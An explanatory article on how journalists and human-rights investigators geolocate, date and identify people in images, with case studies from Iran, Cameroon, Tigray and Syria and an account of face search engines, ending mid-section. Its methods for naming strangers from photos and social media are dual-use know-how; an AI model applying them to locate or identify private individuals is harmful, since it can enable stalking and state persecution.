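# Geolocating images and identifying people in journalism and human-rights investigation, and what AI models should allow

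## What open-source investigators do and the terms they use

Open-source investigation uses material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posted videos, satellite images and public records. Journalists, human-rights researchers and people who document war crimes rely on it most in places they cannot go. Much of their work is trying to work out where a photo or video was taken and who is in it. General-purpose AI models can now attempt both, but the companies that offer these models withhold some of this help because stalkers and secret police want the same information.

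### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A week later, President Trump said Iran had done it.

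Outside reporters could not reach the site, so they worked from what appeared online. One journalist who has long covered Iran from open sources writes in New Lines Magazine about scanning Telegram channels that first morning and learning about the school within an hour. The most important clip came later, on 8 March, when Mehr News, a semi-official Iranian agency, posted seven seconds of video showing a missile hitting a building.

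The research collective Bellingcat first worked out where the video was filmed, and The New York Times and NPR then checked the location independently. The Times matched piles of debris and a dirt path worn across some grass to satellite images from the days after the strikes. It concluded that the video was filmed from a construction site opposite a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a report that also ran in The Irish Times as *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026). In *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, NPR's Geoff Brumfiel (2026) identified the same construction site and also matched the sign at the entrance of a clinic inside the compound.

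Geolocating the clip showed that the missile struck a clinic next to the school while smoke was already rising from the school's side of the compound. It also meant that nobody had to rely on Mehr, an agency close to one of the warring governments, for the location. Two weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, The Irish Times reported. Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security, was more careful. He told Brumfiel that it looked consistent with a Tomahawk and unlike any known Iranian design, though the poor quality of the video made a precise identification difficult. The United States is the only country in the conflict known to have Tomahawks, so the type of missile was evidence of who fired it.

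The newsrooms knew that the video shows the hit on the clinic but not the one on the school. To link the two, investigators needed the timing and the pattern of damage. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven distinct explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres that includes the school, a pattern that a single stray missile would not easily explain. Because the link is indirect, PolitiFact uses the word "likely" when summing up what Bellingcat, the New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN had each found about American responsibility. By 11 March, The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) and NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) had both cited unnamed officials on a preliminary US military finding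 that the United States was at fault.

Geolocated footage linked the strike to a state's armed forces, but it could not show who had chosen the target or what they knew, and legal blame depends heavily on that. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the target list still classed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had spotted changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

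Images did help with part of the question of fault. Commercial satellite pictures show walls between the school and the base, apparently complete by 2017, and a soccer pitch and playground markings in 2018, so anyone who had checked recent imagery could have seen them. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says senior officials intend to withhold their report until after the elections.

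Other cases require investigators to identify a particular unit or person, not just a country. Malachy Browne, a co-founder of the New York Times's visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute about its work on Bucha, the Ukrainian town where hundreds of civilians were found dead after Russian forces withdrew in 2022. His team wanted to know which Russian unit was responsible and whether the attacks were systematic or random. Knowing where and when an attack happened narrows the list of possible perpetrators. Identifying the soldier or unit responsible may also lead investigators to the officers who gave the orders. Identifying the dead matters too, because a victim's name and age can settle whether an attack killed a fighter or a child.

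### Who does the work, and for whom

Bellingcat, based in the Netherlands, publishes its own investigations and draws on volunteers. The New York Times, the BBC and Reuters have staff who do similar work for a news audience, often within hours of an event. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International run evidence labs and use the findings in reports to press governments to act. These reports sometimes reach prosecutors.

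Mnemonic, a Berlin non-profit that grew out of the Syrian Archive, preserves footage of abuses that social media platforms might delete, so that courts can still examine it years later. Airwars, a British group, keeps records of civilian harm. One of its records from the 2026 war in Iran lists an 11-year-old boy among the dead and notes that staff added the location in May, after they first published the entry (Airwars, 2026). Responsibility can remain in dispute even when the location is settled. In this case, every source that named an attacker blamed the United States and Israel, the US military denied involvement, and Airwars recorded both the accusations and the denial.

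Some volunteers are students whom Amnesty trains at universities. Others are hobbyists who post the coordinates of war footage under a pseudonym, and some of these hobbyists are very good at geolocation.

Errors have different consequences for these groups. A newsroom can print a correction, but a mistake in an archive may go unnoticed until a defence lawyer finds it. This is one reason why investigators who expect their work to be used in court follow the Berkeley Protocol, a set of international standards for digital evidence. The groups also differ in how easily they can show who they are. A BBC reporter has an employer and a work address, but it can be hard for an AI company to tell a pseudonymous volunteer with ten years' practice from any other user.

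### From the Arab Spring to the newsroom desk

The practice is about fifteen years old in its present form. In late 2010 and early 2011, Storyful, a company in Dublin, began watching social media for newsworthy events. Revolutions were spreading through Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria, and people there were posting huge amounts of video. Browne, who worked at Storyful then, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms did not know how far to trust this material, and that Storyful developed ways to verify it in response. The work was called open-source reporting at the time, and the term "visual investigation" came later.

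Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* credits the independent groups Storyful, SITU Research, Forensic Architecture, Bellingcat, Airwars and Syrian Archive with pioneering open-source methods, which gained international prominence when reporting on the ground in Syria became too dangerous. Large newsrooms took up the methods later. Browne joined the New York Times in 2016 and pitched a team of specialist reporters who would sit with video and graphics journalists. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) dates the paper's "Visual Investigations" feature to 2017. The Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde, CNN, the BBC and the Financial Times also formed teams.

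Successful investigations gave the field a reputation for certainty that its methods could not always support. On 17 October 2023 an explosion struck the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Several newsrooms first repeated the local health ministry's statement blaming an Israeli strike, and visual investigation teams then examined the footage. According to Columbia Journalism Review, some of their findings contradicted one another, some were inconclusive and some were wrong, and editors' notes and amendments followed. The teams were experienced and had much the same clips, which showed an explosion and its aftermath but could not show who had caused it.

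Visual investigation has continued to spread. In *Visual investigations become a mainstay of news*, Ståle Grut predicted that in 2025 it would move from niche desks into ordinary newsroom routine as the tools became easier to use. That seems about right. By February 2026, the Minnesota Star Tribune, a regional paper, was checking video of two killings against official accounts, as were the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN (Poynter, 2026). The same article describes using an AI video generator to make a realistic doorbell-camera video of a masked assailant in a few minutes, which is a newer difficulty for this work.

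### Four terms

*Verification*, the broadest of these terms, means checking that an image shows the event, place, time and people it is said to show. Genuine footage of a missile strike in an earlier war would fail verification if someone reposted it with "Minab" in the caption.

*Geolocation* means using what is visible in an image to work out where it was taken. The dirt path and the clinic sign in Minab are typical clues. Investigators compare such features with maps, satellite images and street-level photographs until only one place fits. Ideally, they identify the exact spot where the camera stood rather than just the town.

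*Chronolocation* means working out when an image was taken or an event happened, using clues such as shadows, weather or construction work. In Minab, Al Jazeera (2026) found that satellite images still showed the school intact at 10:23 a.m., while Iranian sources said that a missile had hit it by 10:45. This puts the strike within a 22-minute window, though the later limit depends on testimony. After Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used the position of the sun to argue that the strikes were apparently separated in time.

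*Identification* means naming a person in an image, by face or by other clues. Investigators often rely on the other clues, such as a name tape on a uniform, a tattoo, or a friend's caption under a holiday photo. They often have to establish first that the same person appears in different clips. GIJN describes a case in which a distinctive haircut seemed to link the man in one clip to the man in the next. Because the footage had a short gap in which he was out of view, the reporters didn't claim that he was the same person.

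### One face against one, and one face against many

Software can work with faces in two ways, and people who argue about "facial recognition" often mean different ones.

A *one-to-one* comparison takes two images and estimates whether they show the same person. The program converts each face to a list of numbers, measures the distance between the two lists, and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. (Engineers call this face verification, which is different from verifying footage.) An investigator uses it when they already have a candidate, for example when someone has said that the soldier in a video is a certain sergeant, and the sergeant has a public profile with photographs to compare against the video.

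A *one-to-many* search starts with a single face and no suggested identity. The program compares that face with every face in a collection and returns the most similar ones. A face search engine does this with a large collection of images, and the results often lead to pages that include a name.

Searching a large collection of faces is much more likely to produce a false match than comparing a single pair. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At the same threshold, a search through ten million faces will return about ten strangers on average, even if the right person isn't in the collection. In general, the expected number of false matches is the error rate per comparison multiplied by the size of the collection. The strangers returned will also tend to resemble the person being sought, because the program selects for resemblance, so a human checker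 may struggle to reject them.

The methods also differ in how they can be misused. One-to-many search can reveal the name, and perhaps the address, of a stranger on a train. One-to-one comparison can't do that because the user must already have a name, but a police officer who suspects a particular student can still use it to confirm that she is the masked woman in a protest video. Searching a short closed list, such as the forty members of one military unit, falls between the two. It produces few false matches and can only identify people already on the list, so it is closer to a comparison than to a search of the whole internet.

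### Models, refusals and rules

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Software turns the picture into numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question to produce a reply piece by piece, using patterns learned in training. The model does not search a map or a database of faces unless the provider (the company that offers the model) has connected it to a search tool. Its answer is a lead, meaning a suggested place or name that has not yet been independently confirmed.

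A user can ask such a model to do either kind of face task. Asking whether two photos show the same man calls for a one-to-one comparison. Asking who a photo shows is in effect a one-to-many comparison against the captioned photographs in the model's training data, so a head of state is far easier to name than an infantry private.

Providers limit the use of their models in several ways that users tend not to distinguish. In a *refusal*, the model declines all or part of a request, and the user can rephrase it, move on or try another tool. A *usage rule* is a written term governing what customers may do with the product, and it applies whether or not the model declines. A model may describe a stranger's likely home street even though the rules forbid tracking people, or refuse a photo comparison that no rule forbids. In a *suspension*, the provider blocks a customer's account. This can be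 by far the most serious of the three for an investigator, because it also cuts off translation, transcription and everything else they used the account for, perhaps in the middle of a case.

A blanket refusal is a refusal of every request of a certain kind, regardless of its purpose, who sent it or who is depicted. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that should have been answered. Identifying an over-refusal therefore requires a view on which tasks a general AI model should help with, and for whom, which is the matter in dispute. A journalist who wants to find where the Minab video was filmed and a man who wants to find the street in the background of his former wife's latest photo may type the same sentence. Critics of AI companies sometimes overlook the distinction and treat blanket refusals and over-refusals as the same.

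## Establishing where and when an image was taken

A model that suggests where a video was filmed has done, at best, one step of the verification. Investigators also have to preserve the file so that others can trust it, check that it isn't old or fabricated, and document their steps well enough for a colleague to reach the same answer. They try to do the quickest checks first, because finding an older copy in five minutes can save a day of studying satellite images.

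### From the file to a search area

Investigators preserve the original first, since posts that show abuses often disappear. The European Broadcasting Union's guide for journalists, *Investigative geolocation*, recommends saving the whole web page instead of a screenshot and computing a SHA-256 hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so a matching hash years later shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator collected it, though it can't show that the video was genuine when collected. The guide also recommends keeping a log of the original address, the tools used, the coordinates and the clues that confirmed the location.

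Investigators then run a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture or video frame online. If footage said to show last night's missile strike appears in a post from 2019, the claim is false and they can stop there. An older copy may also have a caption that gives the location. In an exercise from M_osint's guide *Geolocation Methods*, searching for a photo of a hospital in Egypt leads to a newspaper report that names the district and street. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because search engines cover only part of the web.

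Investigators next do an initial check for fabrication. They go through the best available copy frame by frame, looking for blurred patches, inconsistent shadows and objects that move implausibly. They also trace the account that first posted it. They can rarely finish this check so early, because one of the better ways to detect an invented scene is to compare it with the real place.

They then list the visible clues, including ones that seem useless, and sort them. M_osint starts with things that can't move. A shop sign usually stays where it is, but a car with Belgrade plates may be parked in Cairo. The EBU guide starts with large features such as bridges, rivers and mountains to narrow the location to a city or small region, then moves to lamp posts, kerbs and power lines.

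Investigators narrow the region mostly by ruling places out. Bellingcat's *More than Mountaineering* (2023) does this with PeakVisor, an app that draws mountain skylines. The article starts with a photo of a burial on sloping ground, rules out everything on the map that is too high or steep, or too low or flat, and keeps the slopes with a view uphill to a line of peaks.

If the hour is known, the sun's position can also rule places out. In a tutorial that GIJN republished, Bellingcat's Youri van der Weide looked for the balcony from which a Portuguese speaker had filmed an Instagram video, time-stamped 4:31 p.m. on 22 November 2020. He guessed Lisbon. At that hour the sun was southwest of the city, and in the video it is over the sea to the right of the person filming, so the camera faced south and the avenue along the shore ran east to west. That excluded everything south of the river Tagus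 and most of the shore northeast of the city. He followed the remaining coast westwards until he found a four-lane avenue with a row of palms, in Oeiras. The search took five to ten minutes. A vision-language model can also suggest a region at this stage, as a lead.

### Matching the scene and placing the camera

Because a map shows a place from above, it helps to sketch a video's scene from the same angle before comparing the two. M_osint did this with a video of Russian military vehicles that had no readable signs and was said to have been filmed in the Ukrainian city of Kherson in March 2022. The sketch showed a crossing of two side streets, a strip of trees between the pavement and the road, and low houses with pitched roofs in front of taller buildings. M_osint then searched the city for that arrangement. Masts and other tall, thin objects are hard to see from above, but First Draft's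 *Ukraine and MH17* points out that their shadows are often visible in satellite images.

A match is stronger evidence when the feature is rare. Bellingcat's *Stunt Geolocation* (2015) compares a photo of a vehicle on a road with Google's street-level imagery. The dashed lines and two poles matched, but thousands of roads have those. A crack through one of the dashes, with a patch of discolouration around it, confirmed the location.

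The last step is to find the exact spot where the camera stood. If a lamp post in the photo stands directly in front of a distant minaret, the camera must have been on the straight line that runs on the map from the minaret through the lamp post and beyond it. A step to either side would have made the two objects separate in the picture. A second pair, such as the corner of a wall in front of a chimney, gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. Surveyors call this resection. TracePoint, a free browser tool, applies it to photographs. A vertical line drawn through the picture passes through near and far objects, and the user finds those objects on the map to get each line of sight.

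Some pairs locate the camera much more precisely than others. If the near landmark is *d* metres from the camera and the far one is *g* metres behind it, an error of one metre sideways in the near landmark's mapped position shifts the line by 1 + *d*/*g* metres at the camera. With the lamp post 50 metres away and the minaret 500 metres behind it, the shift is 1.1 metres. If the two distances were swapped, it would be 11 metres. Moving one line sideways by a metre also moves the point where two lines cross by 1/sin θ metres, where θ is the angle between them. That is one metre for lines at right angles, but nearly six when they meet at 10 degrees. A third pair is a useful check, because three lines seldom meet at a single point and the size of the triangle between them gives a rough idea of the error.

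In mountains, the map may be too coarse to match against footage. Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) describes how the organisation located phone videos of soldiers killing unarmed men near Mahibere Dego, in the Ethiopian region of Tigray. The men's shadows were longer than their height, and the last clips were filmed at dusk, so it was late afternoon and the shadows had to point roughly northeast. This ruled out many of the area's escarpments. One of those left looked right, but its skyline in Google Earth didn't quite fit the footage.

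The team suspected that the terrain model was inaccurate. Google's height data for such areas can be wrong by more than five metres, and at this site it smoothed away any detail smaller than about 65 to 85 metres. So they loaded the terrain into 3D software, reconstructed the phone's movement from the video, and put model bushes where a satellite picture showed dark spots. As the virtual camera moved, the model bushes stayed in line with those in the footage. The ground in the foreground was about two metres off, within the known error.

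Finally, somebody else should repeat the work, ideally from the image alone, because a colleague who is shown a pin on a map and asked whether it matches will tend to see a match. The Tigray videos were tested this way by accident, when BBC Africa Eye, Bellingcat and the American outlet Newsy investigated them separately from Amnesty. Their location was about 250 metres from Amnesty's. Amnesty thought the slope there was too steep, but allowed that the error in Google's data might be larger at that spot than it had assumed. The difference didn't matter for establishing where the massacre happened, but it would matter a great deal if the dispute were about which of two neighbouring houses a shot came from.

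### Dating by shadow

An upright object, its shadow and the sun's ray form a right-angled triangle, so

tan(sun elevation) = object height / shadow length

where the elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. A 2-metre post with a 3.46-metre shadow gives 2 / 3.46 = 0.578, and the angle with that tangent is about 30 degrees. Only the proportion matters, so an investigator can measure both lengths on a screen without knowing how tall the post is.

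An investigator who knows only that the sun was thirty degrees above the horizon can infer almost nothing about when the picture was taken, because the sun reaches that height twice on most days in most places. Adding the place and date narrows it to two possible times. Shadows point roughly west in the morning and roughly east in the afternoon, so the shadow's direction shows which time is right. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) describes a real case with nearly the same proportions as the post. In a video of people watching an airstrike on Zabid, in Yemen, on 12 May 2015, a man's shadow is 1.74 times his height. According to SunCalc, a free website that calculates the sun's position for any place and time, shadows there had that ratio at 16:14. The ratio would have been 1.51 a quarter of an hour earlier and 2.02 a quarter of an hour later, so the article gives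 a window of 15 minutes either side. It also tries the method on a photo from Jerusalem and gets 09:37, compared with the camera's recorded time of 09:43.

If the place and hour are known, the sun's elevation gives two possible dates. In Prague, the midday sun stands at 30 degrees in late February and again in the third week of October. Bare or yellowing trees might then show which date is right.

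An investigator who knows only the place can still get somewhere by measuring the shadow's compass direction as well as its length. The two angles together give the sun's declination δ, which is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at that moment:

sin δ = sin φ sin *h* + cos φ cos *h* cos *A*

Here φ is the latitude, *h* the sun's elevation and *A* its compass bearing, measured clockwise from north. Except at the solstices, the sun has each declination twice a year, so the method gives an hour and two possible dates. The dates are most precise around the equinoxes, when the declination changes by about 0.4 degrees a day. Around the solstices it hardly changes for weeks, and the method can't distinguish early June from early July.

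The measurement needs level ground, a shadow roughly at right angles to the camera's line of sight, and a lens with little distortion. Even a barely visible slope can spoil it. If the ground slopes down at 5 degrees away from the sun, the post's shadow stretches from 3.46 to about 4.1 metres, and the formula gives 26 degrees instead of 30. In Zabid, that error would have put the estimated time off by a quarter of an hour.

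### Dating by what changes

Many images have no usable shadow, so investigators look for things in the scene that change over time and work out the earliest and latest dates on which the scene could have looked as it does in the image. The image can never have been taken after the date it was first uploaded.

Bellingcat's *Chronolocation* (2023) dates a photo of İstiklal Avenue in Istanbul to the autumn of 2016. The photo shows a mural on the hoarding around a building site, and a banner with the dates 28 September to 12 November but no year. The muralist had posted a picture of himself at work on 8 October 2015, which gave a provisional earliest date. The building behind the hoarding reopened in September 2017, so the mural had presumably gone by then. Street-level imagery from October 2015 shows the mural but no banners, which ruled out 2015.

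No street-level imagery existed for that year, so Bellingcat used visitors' live streams, because a live stream has a certain date and an ordinary upload may be months old. The streams showed that the banners on the avenue changed colour several times during a festival. The yellow and navy ones in the photo first appeared on 18 October, and white and yellow ones had replaced them by 10 November. That narrowed the date from an unknown year to about three weeks. Often an investigation needs less precision, such as only whether a photo could have been taken before a certain battle.

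### *Anatomy of a Killing*

In July 2018 a video spread online showing men in uniform leading two women and two small children down a dusty track, blindfolding them and shooting them 22 times. Many people said it came from Cameroon, whose army was fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in the far north. The government's spokesman, Issa Tchiroma Bakary, called it fake news. According to the BBC's *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, he said it had been filmed in Mali and that soldiers in that part of Cameroon didn't wear such uniforms. The Intercept's *Cameroon's Soldiers Execute Women and Children* (2018) reported that Amnesty International soon published an analysis contradicting him.

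BBC Africa Eye, an investigative unit, spent three months investigating the video with Amnesty and a group of volunteers, and published *Anatomy of a Killing* on 24 September 2018. The investigation by Leroy and Strick, titled *Cameroon atrocity* on the BBC's page, set out to show where and when the killings happened and who was responsible.

To find the place, they started with the background, a mountain ridge and a cluster of buildings. Poynter reports that the volunteers were already searching Google Earth when a tip told them to look near Zelevet, a small town close to the Nigerian border. The ridge line in the video matched the terrain there. They then slowed the footage down and matched details on the ground to satellite images. *How to get started with open-source investigations*, for which the team was interviewed, puts the spot just outside the village of Krawa Mafa. The tip told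 them where to look, but anyone can check the result by comparing the ridge with the video, without knowing who sent the tip.

The team compared the buildings near the track in the video with satellite images from different years, which show when structures went up and came down. This set the earliest and latest possible dates for the footage. The team then used the soldiers' shadows to work out the angle and direction of the sun, which narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

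That window falls just after the spring equinox, when dating by shadow works best. Its 16 days correspond to about six degrees of declination, a reasonable margin of error for measurements from a shaky phone video. But the sun follows the same paths again between about 7 and 23 September, and repeats both periods every year, so shadows alone could not have established the season or the year. The result also depends on the buildings and other evidence.

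To identify the men, the team first matched their rifles and uniforms to those of soldiers in an old Channel 4 News report from Cameroon, then searched Facebook. The BBC identified three gunmen, whom The Intercept (2018) names as Cyriaque Bityala, Barnabas Donossou and a Lance Corporal Tsanga. All three were on a list of seven soldiers the government had already arrested. The film therefore can't have caused the arrests, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Cameroon troops jailed 10 years for murder of four civilians* says they came after Amnesty presented its evidence. The communications minister later acknowledged that Cameroonian soldiers had carried out the killings, according to an update in the BBC's *Cameroon*.

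The seven went on trial before a military court in August 2019. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court convicted five of them on 17 August 2020 and sentenced them on 21 September. Four received ten years and the fifth two years. The court acquitted the other two, who appear in the video, on the ground that they had only watched. StopBlaBlaCam's *Zeleved summary execution* (2020) lists the convictions:

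| Convicted soldier | Finding | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant Cyriaque Bityala | Murder and violation of orders | 10 years |
| Barnabas Donossou Gorvo, first-class soldier | Murder and violation of orders | 10 years |
| Jean Baptiste Tchanga Chiengang, first-class soldier | Murder and violation of orders | 10 years |
| Captain Étienne Fabassou | Complicity in murder and violation of orders | 10 years |
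| Private Ghislain Landry Ntientche | Convicted over filming the killings | 2 years |

Two of the BBC's three names clearly appear there. The third, Tsanga, is probably the man named on the Cameroonian site as Tchanga Chiengang, although the spelling and rank differ. Nobody outside the court can say how much the geolocation influenced the judges' decision, because the trial was closed to the public and the judges did not publish their reasons. A lawyer with access to the case file told Human Rights Watch that he didn't know what evidence they had considered. One of the convicted men's lawyers announced an appeal.

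### How the method fails

Different places can look alike or share a name, especially chain shops, petrol stations and housing blocks. In the hospital exercise, M_osint's first result on the map was a Badrawy Hospital in Alexandria whose front looked nothing like the photo. The right one was another branch in a different part of the city. On the coast road from Egypt to Libya, M_osint had to check about a dozen petrol stations of the same brand to find the one with a building before it and a half-built one after it. A wrong match usually lacks a feature that should be there, so investigators who count only the features that fit will miss the error.

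*Old imagery.* A feature may also be missing from a satellite picture of the right place because the picture is old. Van der Weide warns that the roundabout in his Lisbon video was so new that the satellite pictures Google displays by default might not include it. An investigator can check the date of the satellite picture and look for one taken closer to the time of the video. If the roundabout is still missing in a picture from the month after the video, the place is wrong.

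*Altered imagery.* Satellite and aerial images are sometimes edited to hide sensitive sites. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) collects examples. Yandex, the Russian map service, had covered a military site near St Petersburg with copied squares of forest, and the South Korean service Naver had done much the same to a military area in Seoul. In 2013 the researcher Hans Kristensen bought an aerial photo of Volkel, a Dutch air base, in which trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons store. Repeated patches reveal a crude edit, but a more careful one, perhaps made with AI, may only be noticeable by comparison with another company's image of the same ground. The EBU guide therefore recommends at least two independent mapping sources. An investigator with only one could reject the correct location because the building in the video had been edited out of the map.

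AI-generated scenes damage geolocation the most, because investigators have long treated a successful match as a sign that footage is real. A forger can start with a genuine picture of a street and add smoke and bodies. Every window will still match the real street, but that shows only that the street exists.

This may already have happened with footage of a real attack. Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran in June 2025. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, and fact-checkers declared the video genuine, partly because they could identify where the buildings were. One worked out the coordinates of both explosions. AI-detection specialists then found blurring around parts of the frame and noticed that the blast moved motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. It is still unclear whether the video is real, according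 to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human-rights group WITNESS ("OSINT" is short for open-source intelligence). They also consider Israel's video of its strike on Evin prison, which major newsrooms had validated, a convincing fabrication of a real event.

Strick describes a similar case from March 2026. The Tehran Times published "before" and "after" satellite pictures of an American radar said to be in Qatar. The German broadcaster DW traced the site to a naval base in Bahrain and found that the "before" picture was genuine and the "after" picture was AI-generated. Other satellite images showed real damage at the base, so what the fake picture showed had partly happened.

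Investigators can often spot a fully invented scene when they try to locate it, because the windows, wires or shadows don't match any real place. WITNESS, writing when the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2 were new, did not expect this weakness to last. Edits to genuine footage are harder to catch, and detection software often fails on the small, compressed files that circulate in a war.

Checking the date can still expose some of these fakes. WITNESS started with a photo of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, after a fire gutted the building in July 2025. It used an image editor to restore the building and added a security-camera time stamp of 15 October 2025. The AI model Gemini accepted the time stamp, citing the shadows as support, and mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the building still looked like that. A person who knew the town or checked for later pictures of the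 building would have rejected the image.

The best protection against forgery is material the forger didn't control: a second video shot from another angle by someone unconnected with the first, satellite pictures of the damage, a witness, or the original file from the person who filmed it. When a claim rests on one clip, even a perfect geolocation doesn't prove it, and investigators should say so when they publish.

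Someone who has spent two days on a candidate location is prone to confirmation bias. They want the location to be right, so they start to find a reason for every mismatch, such as that a tree was cut down or the lens distorted the ridge. Any one of these reasons may be true, which makes the habit hard to notice in oneself. The usual symptom is a growing number of excuses, each made up after the mismatch appeared.

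Amnesty's team in Tigray also attributed a mismatch to the terrain model, but they limited their adjustments to the model's published error of 5.6 metres. The other team's location would fit only with a larger adjustment, so Amnesty's team did not make it and reported the disagreement.

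## Identifying a person in an image, and how it goes wrong

A person's identity is harder to check than a location. Anyone who doubts a geolocation can compare the video with the landscape, but the evidence for a name is often just that two faces look alike, and many people look alike. Mistakes also do more harm. Investigators who place a massacre 250 metres from where it happened can correct the map, but if they misidentify the killer, an innocent person is accused of murder. So they try to establish a name in several ways, and they treat a matching face as a lead, however close the resemblance.

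### Routes to a name

Investigators can usually identify a person's organisation from a uniform before they can identify the person. A shoulder patch or vehicle number can narrow the search from an army to a brigade, and occasionally a name tape identifies the soldier. But soldiers borrow jackets, and some remove their patches before committing a crime.

Investigators can also check who controlled the road on the day of the killing, which may narrow the candidates to the few dozen men at one checkpoint.

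Investigators often find a person's name in other people's posts. A soldier may put nothing online, but a cousin may upload wedding photos that show him, and comrades may name him in tributes if he dies. Other people in a photo can also help identify him. GIJN's *Facial Recognition Made Easy* describes how fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack examined a photo of a man in uniform whom British and American outlets had presented as a retired Russian general, back on duty for the war in Ukraine. PimEyes, a face search engine, found no matches for his face but found matches for two other people in the photo. Further investigation showed that the man was a former border guard.

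Witnesses who knew the person in life can be better than any of this, since people recognise familiar faces far more reliably than unfamiliar ones. But they may know only a nickname, bear a grudge, or be repeating a name they saw on social media.

Face search is the fastest way to identify a person in an image and the easiest to misuse. In the GIJN guide, the Dutch investigator Henk van Ess warns reporters not to rely on it alone and tells them to cross-check its results and talk to an editor about how they plan to use it. Even when they have the right name, reporters still have to decide whether to publish it.

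### The Tadamon killings

In Paris in June 2019, a Syrian friend showed the genocide scholar Uğur Ümit Üngör a video of men in military dress leading blindfolded civilians to a pit, one at a time, and shooting them. Üngör and his colleague Annsar Shahhoud eventually had 27 such clips, which by their count document the killing of 288 people. They tell the story in New Lines' *How a Massacre of Nearly 300 in Syria Was Revealed*.

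A time stamp on one file gave the date, 16 April 2013. Finding the place took longer. The investigators misread some red graffiti as the name of a nearby town, Yalda, so they first contacted activists and rebels who had been active there. Residents then recognised the street in still images as one in Tadamon, a district of southern Damascus, and geolocation specialists confirmed the spot from the nine pillars of a building beside the pit.

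Naming the killers was harder still. The two main gunmen wore no insignia. One wore green fatigues and a fishing hat and the other wore grey, which suggested they belonged to different organisations. Neither addressed the other by name, and their accents could have been those of any government employee in the capital. Several interviewees recognised the man in the hat, but only as "Abu Ali", a common nickname among Syrian intelligence officers.

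The researchers did have "Anna", a Facebook profile they had created in 2018 to observe and interview perpetrators. Anna was supposedly a young, pro-government woman from Homs studying abroad, and by 2019 her friends included soldiers, militiamen and intelligence agents. The killings looked routine and would have required secrecy, so Üngör and Shahhoud guessed that at least one gunman worked in intelligence. They spent months going through the pages of the units active in that part of the city before they recognised the man in the hat, by eye, in a photo of Military Intelligence's Branch 227.

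His name was Amjad Yousef. He had looked straight into a high-definition camera in the footage, and a horizontal scar on his left eyebrow was visible both there and on Facebook. Branch 227 was responsible for Damascus province, which fitted the location. The most persuasive clue was a post in which he mourned a dead friend, Najib al-Halabi, who was recognisable as the second gunman. Someone else tagged Halabi on a page for the "martyrs" of Tadamon. A stranger might look like Yousef and even have a similar scar, but would be very unlikely also to have lost a close friend who looked like the other killer.

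Yousef accepted Anna's friend request and talked to her over six months, including in two long video interviews. He told her that he had killed many people in revenge for his brother's death. When the researchers revealed that they had the footage, he first denied being the man in it, then said he had only been arresting someone, and then said that it was his job and he was proud of it. His first admission could have been a boast to an admirer. The later one is harder to dismiss because he was answering a question about a particular video, and the face, scar, unit and friend already pointed to him.

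The Guardian published some of the footage in April 2022. Four years later, according to Reuters' *Main suspect in Syria's Tadamon massacre arrested, ministry says*, Syria's new government arrested Yousef near his home town in Hama province, where he had been hiding since Bashar al-Assad fell at the end of 2024. Shahhoud told Reuters that for years she had felt he was after her.

The public prosecutor received his file on 8 November 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *قُتِل فيها 500 مدني.. محاكمة أمجد يوسف في "مجزرة التضامن* (2026). The file goes next to an investigating judge, so he has not yet stood trial. Asharq Al-Awsat's *اكتشاف مقبرة جماعية جديدة جنوب دمشق* reports that the Interior Ministry has broadcast a confession in which he admits killing dozens of civilians and burning their bodies without direct orders. A filmed confession by a man in custody adds little to the identification,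 and his claim about orders fits badly with the organised operation that the researchers describe.

The number of victims is also unsettled. The three clips of Yousef and Halabi shooting people show 41 victims. Emarat Al Youm reports 500 dead, and some residents speak of several thousand across the district. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that people found an eighth mass grave there the day after the ministry referred the case. The number of victims affects what a court can convict Yousef of, but not whether he is the man in the hat.

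### How a face search engine works

Üngör and Shahhoud spent months looking through pages for a face they knew, while a face search engine searches a far larger collection in seconds.

The software finds the face in the uploaded picture, crops it and turns it so the eyes are level. A neural network then converts the crop into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Engineers train the network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until its lists are similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. The company has already done the same with the faces it collected from the web, and stored each list with the address of the page where the picture appeared.

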